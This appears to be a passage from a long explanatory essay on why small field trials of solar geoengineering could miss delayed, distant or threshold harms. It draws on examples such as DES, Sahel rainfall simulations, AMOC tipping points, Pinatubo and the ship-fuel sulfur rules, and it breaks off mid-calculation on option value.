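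Between 1966 and 1969, doctors in Boston saw several young women with a vaginal cancer that was almost unknown at their age. Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer compared eight patients, born between 1946 and 1951, with 32 women of similar age born in the same hospitals. In 1971 they reported that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol (DES) during pregnancy, while none of the other 32 mothers had. Later that year the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women.

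The women in the Chicago trial had enrolled about 20 years earlier. The harm fell on their daughters, most of whom were still small children when the results came out. Even a much longer trial would probably have missed it. Later studies put the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters. The roughly 800 women who took DES in Chicago would have had about 400 daughters. If investigators had followed all of them into adulthood, the expected number of cases would have been 0.4, and the chance of finding none would have been about two-thirds.

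Eight patients were enough to reveal the harm in Boston because the cancer was so rare that a cluster stood out. If DES had caused a modest increase in a common disease, doctors might never have connected the increase with a drug that the patients' mothers had taken two decades earlier. Delayed harms from SAI would mostly be increases in common problems, such as poor harvests.

### When the control group is also affected

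Distance causes trouble for a simple arithmetical reason. Let Y be the outcome in a region without any intervention, d the effect only on the treated region, and s an effect that reaches treated and untreated regions alike:

treated region = Y + d + s

untreated region = Y + s

difference = d

The shared effect s cancels, however large it is. If SAI reduced rainfall by 12% in one country and 10% in its neighbour, comparing the two would show a loss of 2%. Adding more countries with the same shared loss would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 12%.

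An intervention's effect on the untreated group is called a spillover. It can be beneficial, as when a vaccine protects unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of a disease. A trial that compares vaccinated people with their unvaccinated neighbours would then underestimate the vaccine's benefit.

Comparing a region with its own past keeps s in the result, but it also includes every other change over the period, including global warming and El Niño. Researchers would then again have to look for a signal in natural variation.

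### Drought in the Sahel

In the Arctic simulations that Robock and his co-authors cited, the most serious harm was to monsoons thousands of kilometres from the release, so a team studying only Arctic sea ice could have called the experiment a success.

*Asymmetric forcing from stratospheric aerosols impacts Sahelian rainfall* (Haywood, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined the danger of cooling one hemisphere more than the other. A belt of heavy rain near the equator tends to move away from the cooler hemisphere. The Sahel, a dry strip of land south of the Sahara, gets most of its rain when the belt moves north in summer. Cooling the Northern Hemisphere keeps the belt further south, which dries out the Sahel.

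They simulated the injection of 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year into one hemisphere from 2020 to 2070. About 85% of the resulting particles stayed in that hemisphere. The planet cooled by 0.7 to 0.8 °C whichever hemisphere they chose, but the results for the Sahel were opposite:

| Simulation | Years out of 50 with below-average rain in the Sahel |
|---|---:|
| No injection | 11 |
| Northern Hemisphere only | 44 |
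| Southern Hemisphere only | 1 |

Northern injection reduced plant growth in the Sahel by 60 to 100%. Southern injection more than doubled it, but north-east Brazil lost rain and vegetation. The two programmes had almost the same effect on global temperature, so that measure alone would not have revealed these regional differences.

Real eruptions give this result some support. Three of the four driest Sahel summers between 1900 and 2010, measured against the local trend, followed eruptions that put most of their particles into the Northern Hemisphere. However, two of the three followed the same eruption, El Chichón in Mexico in 1982, which coincided with a strong El Niño. This evidence therefore comes from two eruptions, and only one of them, Katmai in Alaska in 1912, did not coincide with a strong El Niño. *Impact of volcanic aerosol hemispheric symmetry on Sahel rainfall* (2020) also calls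 for more accurate data on how past eruptions spread particles across latitudes, because climate models need these data to reproduce such effects.

A harm this large would not be hard to detect if somebody measured it. If operators treated six or more dry years in ten as a warning, and years were independent, northern injection would trigger the warning more than 99% of the time and an untouched climate only about 1% of the time. But dry years in the Sahel come in runs, as they did from the 1970s to the 1990s, so false alarms would be more common. Rain gauges in West Africa would still be far more useful than another instrument on the aircraft. Researchers know to put them there because a model has predicted the drought. A distant harm that no model predicted would be much easier to miss.

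### Nutrients and clouds

Ocean iron fertilisation could cause harm that is distant and delayed. In much of the Southern Ocean, algae have plenty of nitrate and phosphate but too little iron to use them. Adding iron makes the algae bloom and absorb carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon sinks with them when they die. Researchers fertilised patches of ocean in 13 experiments between 1993 and 2009 and usually got a bloom, which they followed for a few weeks.

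The blooms also use up nitrate and phosphate. Without fertilisation, currents carry much of this nitrate and phosphate north below the surface, and it feeds algae elsewhere when the water rises decades later. Jorge Sarmiento and colleagues estimated in 2004 that nutrients from the Southern Ocean support about three-quarters of biological production in the ocean north of 30°S. Large-scale fertilisation could therefore reduce the food available to tropical fisheries.

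Suppose a bloom uses 100 tonnes of nitrate, 70 of which would have fed algae in the tropics 40 years later. Researchers who compare the patch with the water around it will record 100 tonnes' worth of extra growth, but the ocean as a whole gains only 30 tonnes' worth. They can measure how much nitrate disappears from the patch, but they need a model of ocean currents to find out where it would otherwise have fed algae.

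Marine cloud brightening is a proposal to spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean so that they reflect more sunlight. Its effects may spread far beyond the region where it is used, though supporters sometimes present it as a regional measure. *Diminished efficacy of regional marine cloud brightening in a warmer world* (Wan et al., 2024) simulated brightening off California and near Alaska's Aleutian Islands to protect the western United States from heat. In simulations of today's climate, brightening near the Aleutians cut the risk of dangerous summer heat by 55%, compared with 16% for brightening off California, which is much closer.

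When the researchers repeated the simulations with the climate expected around 2050, the same measures did little for the western United States or made the heat worse. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that summers became hotter in regions including Europe, north-eastern Asia and the central United States. The researchers suspect a change in the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards. Haruki Hirasawa, a climate scientist who was not involved, told the magazine that models give different results for how these currents respond, and cautioned against generalising. If the finding is right, a trial today could measure a real benefit for California that would be gone by 2050.

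Distant effects are hard to establish even in a simulation, where researchers can run the same world with and without the intervention. *Targeted marine cloud brightening can dampen El Niño* (2024) used sets of ten simulations to examine how brightening clouds would alter El Niño's effects on distant regions. The only statistically significant regional change was reduced drying in north-eastern South America. A real trial would provide one run instead of ten, with no matching world without the intervention to compare it to.

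### Measuring harm to people left out

Economists can measure spillovers if they can divide the treated population into many separate groups. From 2007 the French government offered intensive job counselling to young graduates who had been out of stable work for at least six months. A counselled graduate might get a job that would otherwise have gone to somebody else. A standard trial would count this as a success without measuring the other person's loss.

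In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) randomised a job-counselling programme in two steps. They first assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible jobseekers to be offered counselling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then chose at random which jobseekers in each area would get the offer. The untreated jobseekers therefore included some who were competing with counselled neighbours and some in areas with no counselling.

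According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, graduates offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have stable work after eight months than graduates in the same areas who were not offered it. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have stable work than graduates in areas without the programme. The offer therefore improved a graduate's chances by only about 0.4 points compared with areas without the programme. After a year, even the advantage over graduates in the same areas had disappeared.

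In an area with 1,000 eligible graduates, half of them offered counselling, a standard trial would show 12 or 13 extra stable jobs (2.5% of 500). Compared with graduates in areas without the programme, however, the 500 who got the offer gained about 2 jobs and the other 500 lost about 10. These figures are imprecise, and the true net effect could well be close to zero. The loss among graduates not offered counselling (2.1 percentage points) was significant only at the 10% level, and Crépon and colleagues could not show that it grew with the share of people treated, as it should if displacement was the cause. They also had no data on jobseekers who were ineligible for the programme, some of whom may have lost jobs to the graduates too. They concluded that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost.

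The experiment shows that spillovers can be measured in principle. It required many areas with largely separate job markets, including some where nobody was treated. The researchers also had to follow untreated people, and the harm had to appear within months. If graduates from treated areas had taken many jobs in the untreated ones, the problem of the shared effect would have returned.

### One atmosphere

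Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) does not meet the requirement for separate areas, because all countries share one atmosphere. Nobody could give one country a dose of 0% and its neighbour 100%, so a trial would have no separate units to randomise.

One hemisphere cannot serve as a control for the other, although the two are the closest thing to separate areas because most particles stay in the hemisphere where operators release them. In simulations of the Sahel, rain moves because one hemisphere is cooler than the other. Southern injection pushes the rain belt north into Africa and dries north-east Brazil, which lies almost entirely in the Southern Hemisphere. The difference in rainfall between the hemispheres would therefore combine harm in one with benefit in the other, and neither would show what happens without injection.

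Researchers could compare periods instead of regions by switching the injections on and off, as MacMynowski and colleagues recommend. But when a harm acts slowly, the effects of an "on" period carry over into the next "off" period.

Suppose crop yields fall by 0.1% a year while injections are on and do not recover while they are off. In the first two-year "off" period, the loss is zero. Over the next two years, with injections on, it grows from zero to 0.2%, averaging 0.1%. In the second "off" period it stays at 0.2%. The two "off" periods also average 0.1%, so the difference between "on" and "off" is zero. Comparing each "on" period with the average of the "off" periods before and after it removes the steady trend of global warming, but also hides any harm that grows steadily in this way.

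Researchers could detect the harm by comparing the whole test with the decades before it, as the British Antarctic Survey did with ozone. They would then have to separate it from the effects of global warming, changes in farming and everything else that had affected yields in the meantime.

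## Effects that appear only at large scale

A small trial can miss even a harm that is quick, nearby and easy to measure if a small dose does not cause it. A bridge that carries one lorry might collapse under fifty. To predict the effects of a large dose from those of a small one, researchers have to assume something about the response curve, which relates the size of an effect to the size of the dose.

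### The shape of the curve

Suppose that SAI at full strength would do $100 billion of damage a year through some side effect. At lower strengths, the damage might be proportional to the dose or to the square of the dose, or it might begin only above a threshold, such as 60% of the full dose:

| Dose | Proportional to dose | Proportional to its square | Threshold at 60% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | 0 |
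| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| 50% | $50 billion | $25 billion | 0 |
| 100% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |

If the damage is proportional to the square of the dose, a trial at 1% of full strength causes one ten-thousandth of the full damage. A trial that could detect damage of $100 million a year would find the harm proportional to dose but miss the other two harms.

Suppose such a trial detects no damage. The upper limit this sets on damage at full strength depends on the assumed relationship between dose and damage. If damage is proportional to dose, the limit is $10 billion a year. If damage grows with the square of the dose, the limit is $1 trillion a year. If there may be a threshold above 1%, the trial sets no upper limit.

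The toxicologists in Weinberg's example extrapolate in the other direction, from high doses to low ones. If they assume that harm is proportional to dose when it actually rises with the square of the dose, they overestimate the risk at low doses, which errs on the side of caution. Anyone who makes the same assumption when extrapolating upwards will underestimate the harm.

Trials at two doses could give some indication of whether harm grows faster than the dose, because doubling the dose doubles a proportional harm but quadruples one that grows with the square of the dose. But at low doses, natural variation may hide both effects. A threshold above the highest dose tested would not show up in either trial.

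### Droplets that grow

An effect that requires two things to meet often grows with the square of their concentration. Doubling the number of droplets in the same volume of air makes collisions about four times as frequent, and collisions make the droplets grow.

Niemeier and Timmreck (2015), in *What is the limit of climate engineering by stratospheric injection of SO2?*, explain why droplet growth matters more in a continuing programme than after an eruption. Each day's sulfur enters air that already holds droplets from earlier months. Some of it forms tiny new droplets, and some condenses on old ones. A tiny droplet merges much more readily with a large one than with another of its own size, so the old droplets absorb the new ones and grow. Even perfect measurements of a 10-tonne release into clean air would not show this effect, because the air holds no older droplets.

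Their simulations of injection at the equator fit this formula, where m is the sulfur dioxide injected each year in millions of tonnes:

forcing = −65 × e^(−(4,492/m)^0.23) W/m²

Injecting 20 million tonnes a year gives about −2 W/m², and 200 million gives about −8.5, so ten times the sulfur produces roughly four times the cooling. Offsetting 5.5 W/m², which might be necessary by 2100 if emissions stayed very high, would take about 90 million tonnes a year. A planner who measured the effect of 10 million tonnes and assumed a proportional response would inject only 48 million and offset about 3.8 W/m².

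The formula also shows the danger of extrapolating beyond the tested range. Niemeier and Timmreck fitted it to injections of 2 to 200 million tonnes. For 10 tonnes a year, it gives an absurdly small forcing of about 10^−41 W/m². Scaling down in proportion from 10 million tonnes would give about 10^−6 W/m².

As the droplets grow, their side effects get worse relative to the cooling. In the same simulations, the infrared radiation that the droplets trapped rose in proportion to the sulfur injected, but the sunlight they reflected rose less. As injections increased from 10 to 100 million tonnes a year, the infrared warming per watt of net cooling nearly doubled. Heckendorn and colleagues (2009), in *The impact of geoengineering aerosols on stratospheric temperature and ozone*, found that large droplets sink and add to the heating that lets water vapour into the stratosphere, where the vapour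 speeds up ozone destruction.

Diminishing returns may matter little for a programme that aims for 1 °C of cooling, but a good deal for one that aims for 5 °C. *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (Lee, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations from four climate models in which sulfur dioxide was injected at 30° north and south, reaching an average of 12.5 million tonnes a year. The haze per tonne clearly declined as the dose rose in only one of the four models. *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios* (Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz, 2026) found a larger effect in the same model over a longer period. Each degree of cooling took 9.5 million tonnes a year in the first 50 years and 13.4 million in the last 50, when the programme was offsetting about 5 °C of warming.

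Another way to avoid the problem would be to use particles that don't grow. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026) describes engineered silica particles. Laboratory tests of how inert they are suggest that their size is unlikely to change much in the stratosphere. If that holds outside the laboratory, a small release would be a better guide to a large one. But no volcano has released these particles, so researchers couldn't use evidence from eruptions.

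### From forcing to climate

Droplet growth affects how much forcing each tonne produces. There is stronger evidence for proportionality in how the climate then responds to that forcing. MacMynowski and colleagues compared simulations in which sunlight varied by 0.5% and by 2%, with peak forcings of 1.2 and 4.8 W/m². Global temperature responded almost in proportion to the forcing. Locally, the temperature change per W/m² in the weaker case was within 25% of that in the stronger case over more than 68% of the Earth's surface and nearly 80% of the land.

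Rainfall responded less regularly. Only about a third of the surface came within 25%, and half came within 33%. Suppose that multiplying the result of a quarter-strength trial by four predicts that full deployment would reduce a region's rainfall by 4%. If the region is in the half that came within 33%, the true reduction could be between 3% and 6%. Elsewhere, the error could be larger.

Some of the mismatch may be noise. The formula that MacMynowski and colleagues used to calculate how long a test would take gives an uncertainty of about 15% in the rainfall response over India as a whole, even after 450 years at 1.2 W/m², and a single small region is noisier than India. The simulations therefore don't show that local rainfall responds out of proportion to the forcing, but they also give little reason to assume that it doesn't. They also can't reveal harms from the droplets themselves, such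 as ozone loss, because they dimmed the sun instead of adding droplets.

Droplets could even make a small trial misleading about the direction of an effect. In *Dependency of the impacts of geoengineering on the stratospheric sulfur injection strategy*, Laakso, Visioni and colleagues (2024) studied how the droplets immediately affect global rainfall, before any change in surface temperature. Condensing vapour heats the air, and over the whole planet this heat roughly balances what the air loses by radiation. Droplets allow more rain by reflecting some of the sunlight that the air below would otherwise absorb, but they also absorb infrared radiation and heat the air, which reduces rainfall.

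Only the first effect levels off as the dose rises. The immediate result was up to 0.85% more rain in one combination of models and up to 3.2% less in another. But in every combination, larger doses pushed the response towards drying, and Laakso and colleagues conclude that an increase would become a decrease at a high enough dose. An operator who saw slightly more rain in a small trial would therefore be wrong to expect a larger programme to bring more still. On top of this immediate effect, the cooling would reduce rainfall.

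### A threshold in the Atlantic

Some systems respond smoothly up to a point and then change abruptly. One example is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Salt makes the water dense enough to sink. If rain or melting ice dilutes the northern water, less of it sinks, so the currents weaken and bring less salt north, which weakens them further.

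The oceanographer Henry Stommel described this feedback in 1961 with a model of two connected boxes of water. Let r be the fresh water added to the northern box, as a fraction of the amount that would make the current collapse. In the simplest version of the model, the current's strength, compared with its strength when r is zero, is

½ × (1 + √(1 − r))

and the time it takes to recover from a small disturbance is proportional to 1/√(1 − r):

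| Fresh water, as a share of the threshold | Strength of the current | Recovery time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 97% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 85% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 72% | 2.2 |
| 96% | 60% | 5 |

Above 100%, the equation for the current's strength has no solution. The current collapses and settles into a weak flow in the opposite direction. An experimenter who tested 10% and extrapolated linearly would expect 110% to weaken the current by about 28%.

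In Stommel's model, the current recovers only when all of the added fresh water is gone. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it means that stopping an intervention as soon as harm appears may be too late.

The real AMOC is far more complicated. *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Dijkstra, 2026) reviews the evidence that the circulation has more than one stable state, and cites reconstructions in which it has already weakened by about 15%. *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (climatetippingpoints.info, 2026) discusses a recent study that projects a weakening of about 51% by 2100 under currently expected emissions. It criticises news reports that mistook this figure for the chance of passing a tipping point.

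SAI would probably help preserve the AMOC by cooling the planet, but how much could depend on choices that seem unimportant at first. Lee and colleagues ran two 150-year simulations with the same targets for global temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles, but with different settings for the algorithm that decided where to inject sulfur. In the first, most of the sulfur was injected at 15° south, and the AMOC kept declining, though more slowly than without SAI. In the second, most was injected at 30° north and south, and the decline stopped.

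Each pattern reinforced itself. A weaker AMOC carried less heat north, which left the Northern Hemisphere cooler, so the algorithm injected more in the south, where injection did less to support the AMOC. Both programmes met their temperature targets, so an operator who checked only those targets would have noticed nothing wrong. Lee and colleagues ran each strategy only once, in a single climate model. Their results challenge the common assumption that only one pattern of injection can meet a given set of targets, but don't show that an operator on the worse path couldn't switch.

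### Early warnings

The recovery times in Stommel's model suggest a way to detect a threshold before crossing it. As a system nears collapse, it recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its natural fluctuations grow larger and last longer. Researchers can look for these changes in existing records without knowing exactly where the threshold is.

The signal is very weak far from the threshold, where a cautious trial would operate. Suppose the current normally takes 10 years to recover. With 10% of the critical amount of fresh water, it would take about 10.5 years. Estimating a recovery time of τ years from an N-year record gives a relative error of about √(2τ/N), so measuring the 10.5-year recovery time to within 5% would require about 8,000 years of data. At 75% of the threshold, the recovery time doubles to 20 years, but measuring it to within 25% would still require more than 600 years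 of data.

Researchers have looked for such signals in the AMOC. Stefan Rahmstorf's *New study suggests the Atlantic overturning circulation AMOC "is on tipping course"* (2024) describes two attempts. Danish researchers used statistical warning signs in 2023, and a study the following year used a signal based on the physics of the current, the amount of fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. Observations suggested that the real AMOC was moving towards the threshold, but did not show when it would get there.

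Predicted dates of collapse are much less reliable. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied a statistical method for predicting collapse to several records of the AMOC, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. A signal can also be false, for example if the weather disturbing the current becomes more variable, or if the quality of the measurements changes over time. The method also assumes that the system approaches the threshold slowly. An intervention that grows faster than the system can respond may carry it past the threshold before the fluctuations change.

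For stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), a convincing warning would be a good reason to stop increasing the dose, but the lack of one would be weak evidence of safety.

### Eruptions as large trials

The eruption of Pinatubo was a natural experiment that briefly put about as much sulfur in the air as a substantial programme would maintain. In the models that Lee and colleagues compared, sulfur stayed in the air for between eight months and a year and a half, so a programme of 12.5 million tonnes a year would keep the equivalent of roughly 8 to 19 million tonnes aloft, compared with the 20 million tonnes from Pinatubo.

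The eruption is good evidence about effects that appear within a year or two, but not about slower harms, which had no time to develop. It cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C and measurably thinned the ozone layer, and the Asian monsoon brought much less rain in the summer of 1992. Unless conditions that year happened to be favorable, a cloud of this size cannot quickly cause global harm much worse than what people saw. The drop in rainfall is harder to interpret, because an El Niño was under way and because short pulses affect rainfall more per degree of cooling than sustained forcing does.

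Pinatubo is also a poor test of droplet growth. Laakso, Niemeier and colleagues (2022) ran the same atmospheric model with two methods of simulating droplets. Both methods match the observations of Pinatubo well, but for continuous sulfur injection at the equator, one produced 88 to 154% more forcing than the other. In the method that produced more forcing, new sulfur tended to form new droplets, while in the other it mostly condensed on existing ones. Pinatubo erupted into fairly clean air, so observations of it do little to show which method is right.

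The difference is large enough to change a decision about SAI. Laakso and colleagues put the two sets of droplets into three climate models. Injecting 40 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year cooled the simulated planet by 4.0 to 5.2 °C with the first method and 2.2 to 2.8 °C with the second.

Agreement between models can therefore be misleading. The four that Lee and colleagues compared gave nearly the same cooling, about 0.11 °C for each million tonnes a year, but their developers represented droplets in similar ways and tuned the models to the same eruptions. The models also differed in how much haze a tonne produces and how much cooling the haze causes, and these differences happened to cancel. Reflective's *supplementary methods* point out that there is little physical reason to expect them to cancel. Combining the lowest values for both steps would give 0.06 °C, and the highest 0.18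 °C.

Smaller eruptions, such as those of Kasatochi and Sarychev, provide even weaker limits. If cooling is proportional to sulfur, Sarychev's 2 million tonnes should have cooled the planet by a tenth as much as Pinatubo, or 0.05 °C. Global temperature naturally varies by about 0.1 °C from year to year, so the cooling would have to reach about 0.2 °C to stand out. The lack of a visible response shows only that the cooling was below about 0.1 °C per million tonnes, four times Pinatubo's rate. Scaled up to Pinatubo's size, that limit would allow 2 °C of cooling.

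Satellites can follow the droplets from such eruptions even when thermometers detect no effect, so the eruptions are useful for testing how models simulate the spread of particles around the globe. In *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs*, Robock, MacMartin and colleagues (2013) recommended planning ahead to monitor the next large eruption, but warned that volcanic ash complicates the comparison with SAI.

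### Cleaner ship fuel

A change in shipping rules gave researchers a large experiment that lasts longer than a year or two. In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, cut the maximum sulfur content of fuel used on the open ocean from 3.5% to 0.5%. Ships' sulfur dioxide emissions fell by about 8 million tonnes a year. Sulfate particles from ship exhaust had been brightening low clouds by making them form more and smaller droplets. This was accidental marine cloud brightening, and the cleaner fuel removed some of the cooling it produced.

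The change was detectable locally. In the south-east Atlantic, ships follow a narrow lane through a region of low cloud. The atmospheric scientist Michael Diamond compared the clouds in the lane with those on either side and reported in 2023 that droplets in the lane had become larger after the rules changed. The neighbouring clouds could serve as a control group because sulfate particles last only days in the lower atmosphere.

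The global effect is still in dispute. Most estimates of the forcing published in 2024 are between about +0.06 and +0.2 W/m². James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 for about +0.5 W/m², which would make the rules an important cause of the record heat of 2023. Also in 2025, Duncan Watson-Parris and colleagues published 18 simulations in which the rules warmed the planet by an average of 0.03 °C between 2020 and 2040. The range was from 0.09 °C of cooling to 0.19 °C of warming, so the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero.

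This suggests that suddenly losing about 0.1 W/m² of cooling does not cause a global disaster within a few years. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of stopping a full SAI programme, which might remove 20 or 30 times as much cooling. It also shows that a weak global test might settle little. Scientists knew the date of the change and roughly how much sulfur it removed, and they had satellite observations throughout, yet five years later their estimates of the forcing differed by a factor of about eight.

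Tonnes of sulfur are a poor basis for comparing stratospheric injection with ship emissions. By Niemeier and Timmreck's formula, injecting 5 million tonnes a year into the stratosphere would have a cooling effect of about 0.55 W/m², several times what most researchers attribute to 8 million tonnes from ships. The ships' sulfur also acted mainly through clouds along busy routes and never reached the ozone layer.

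### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

Physicists have a much better natural trial of whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. CERN, the European physics laboratory, designed the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together with a combined energy of 14 trillion electronvolts. Cosmic rays, mostly protons and other atomic nuclei from space, cause equally violent collisions when they hit the atmosphere with about 100,000 trillion electronvolts (10^17). They need more energy because when a moving proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward.

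A 2008 CERN safety review estimated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least this energy had struck the Earth since it formed. The collider's whole programme would produce about 10^17 collisions, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of at least 100,000 programmes on Earth. If these were fair trials, the rule of three would put the risk from one more programme below 3 in 100,000. The Sun has about 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so its survival would lower the limit to about 3 in a billion.

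The Earth's survival is weak evidence by itself that planet-destroying catastrophes are rare because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, nobody would be here to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. Observations of distant stars don't have this problem, because people would still be alive to notice if stars kept disappearing.

Debris from the two kinds of collision also moves at different speeds. After a cosmic-ray collision, it travels at close to the speed of light, so a dangerous particle might pass through the Earth and escape. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum cancels, so some debris could move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Counting more cosmic rays would not remove this difference, just as more 10-tonne releases would not show how droplets grow in an existing cloud.

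In their 2008 analysis of black holes, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano avoided this flaw by studying dense stars. White dwarfs and neutron stars would stop many of the fast particles that might pass through the Earth. Cosmic rays have been hitting these stars for billions of years, and astronomers can see old stars that have survived.

Climate scientists have no equivalent of these stars. Ice cores record many eruptions of Pinatubo's size or larger over the past 2,500 years, which is reassuring about brief pulses of sulfur. But nobody has measured the effects of millions of tonnes entering the stratosphere every year for decades.

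## Irreversibility and the value of waiting to learn

A trial that reveals a harm helps only if people can still avoid the harm. That depends on what would make the harm irreversible, and people use "irreversible" for several different situations.

Some changes are physically permanent. If SAI dried out the only valley where a frog species lives, no later policy would bring the species back. Other changes reverse only over centuries, which is how long carbon dioxide stays in the air (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026, *The Geoengineering Put*). Others may be reversible, but at a price nobody wants to pay. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, puts the cost of undoing 0.1 °C of warming by removing carbon dioxide at tens of trillions of dollars. That is plausible, because 0.1 °C corresponds to roughly 220 billion tonnes of the gas, which would cost $33 trillion to remove at $150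 a tonne. Politics can also keep a programme going when its operators could safely end it, because the people who benefit from it have more power than the people it harms.

The buildup of SAI droplets is easy to reverse, since they fall out of the atmosphere by themselves once injection stops. But the carbon dioxide whose warming they had masked would still be there.

### Termination shock

If a large SAI programme stopped suddenly, the planet would warm towards the temperature it would have reached without the programme, and much of that warming would arrive within a decade. This rapid warming is called termination shock. According to CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026), Michael Mann and three other climate scientists warned in the Guardian in June 2026 that a programme, once begun, would have to continue for a century or more.

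In 2010, Robock and his co-authors used termination shock as an argument against large tests. They thought a test big enough to have a measurable effect would be hard to stop quickly, because stopping would cause rapid warming and because the industries and workers involved would lobby to keep it going. If a failed harvest forced an end to the test, operators would still have to thin the haze slowly to avoid shocking ecosystems.

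Parker and Irvine replied in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that SAI can be stopped safely in many circumstances. A shock would happen only if the programme was providing a lot of cooling, stopped suddenly, and stayed off for many months.

To decide how much cooling is "a lot", they took 0.2 °C per decade as the fastest acceptable extra warming. Climate models complete about half of their response to a sudden change within ten years, so ending 0.4 °C of cooling would add about 0.2 °C in the first decade. They argue that operators could simply switch SAI off if it provided less than 0.4 °C of cooling. In the model estimates given earlier, 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year would cool the planet by 0.35 to 0.85 °C, so the test Robock and his co-authors had in mind would be near or above that 0.4 °C limit.

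The limit is a judgement, and other researchers set stricter ones. The extra 0.2 °C would add to continuing global warming. In *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026) assume that the fastest safe rate is 0.15 °C per decade in total, and the planet is already warming faster than that.

Operators could end a larger programme by phasing it out. Removing each degree of cooling would take 50 years if they kept the extra warming to 0.2 °C per decade, or 20 years at 0.5 °C per decade. Parker and Irvine note that most people regard the faster rate as dangerous.

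If an accident or attack halted a large programme, there would be some time to restart it. About 92% of the droplets would remain after a month, and their number would take more than eight months to halve. The oceans would delay the warming further. In the two-box model of the climate, a long-running programme that cools the planet by 2 °C would lose only about 0.03 °C of that cooling in the first six months and 0.1 °C in the first year, but 0.75 °C within five years. More detailed models respond faster at first, though Parker and Irvine still expect there would be several months to restart the programme.

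### Whether anyone would restart it

Parker and Irvine assume that SAI equipment would cost about $50 billion, plus $12.5 billion a year to run. World output would have to fall by more than 90% before replacing the equipment cost the 20 largest economies over 1% of their remaining income. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%. Parker and Irvine argue that if several countries kept spare aircraft, only a catastrophe with no precedent in modern history could force a lasting shutdown. A government that wanted to end the programme would also have to stop every other country from continuing it.

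In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues that spreading the system across many countries does not protect it if one country makes all the aircraft and another all the nozzles, because losing either would stop the programme. She adds that a country with its own complete backup could gain control of the world's temperature by sabotaging the shared system. And because governments have failed to take affordable measures against climate change, she considers a low price poor evidence that they would restart SAI.

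The sabotage scenario is speculative, and McKinnon does not claim to know how governments will behave. Her point about affordability is stronger, although a government expecting rapid warming within a few years would have a more urgent reason to act than governments have had so far.

Governments might also stop SAI because of weather it did not cause. Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks* that leaders could blame a natural drought on the programme and abandon it within a few years. Most climate simulations leave out this risk because they assume smooth cooperation and uninterrupted injections.

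Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long programme. Estrada and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of permanent failure each year gives a 64% chance of failure within a century (1 − 0.99^100). A 0.1% chance each year gives about 10%. They also compare SAI with doing nothing in a world that never cuts its emissions. If the masked warming returned within a few years of a failure, SAI reduced the expected damage only when the yearly risk was below about 0.5%. If it returned over 20 years, SAI could still be worthwhile at a yearly risk of up to 4.5%.

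The damage also depends on when SAI fails. In one of their examples, SAI starts in 2020 and fails in 2030, and total damage is 15% higher than if it had never started. In another, it fails in 2050 and the damage is more than four times as high, even though the warming returns over 15 years. Stopping early does much less damage because there is less masked warming to return.

Hartzmark and Shue reach a more favourable conclusion. They assume a 0.5% yearly risk of termination with no possibility of restarting, but still find that people are better off with SAI in their main scenario and in a range of others. Much of the difference probably comes from assumptions about technology and damage, which makes it hard to settle with better data on droplets. Hartzmark and Shue's model allows for breakthroughs in clean energy or carbon removal, which often arrive before SAI begins. Estrada and colleagues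 assume that rapid warming can set off a lasting catastrophe, costing a quarter of world output at 3 °C of warming, and they describe this part of their model as speculative.

Parker and Irvine admit that their safeguards have a drawback. If no country can end SAI alone, people who suffer from it may be unable to end it either, especially if they are poor. Backup aircraft reduce the danger of termination shock but make political lock-in worse.

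They also argue that testing and a slow increase in dose would probably reveal any harm worse than termination shock. This is reasonable for quick, large harms, but much less convincing for harms that take decades to develop or appear only above a certain dose.

### Putting a price on keeping the choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why it can be better to postpone a project that looks worthwhile. They considered whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could later restore. If people will learn more about the value of the wilderness, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, because they can still develop it later but cannot undo development. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, or option value for short. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty,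 irreversibility and the opportunity to learn.

Suppose that a planner can deploy SAI permanently now or run a trial first. Time has two periods. Deployment brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden side effect, in which case the second period brings −60 instead. Deploying now is worth, on average,

10 + (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −60) = 6

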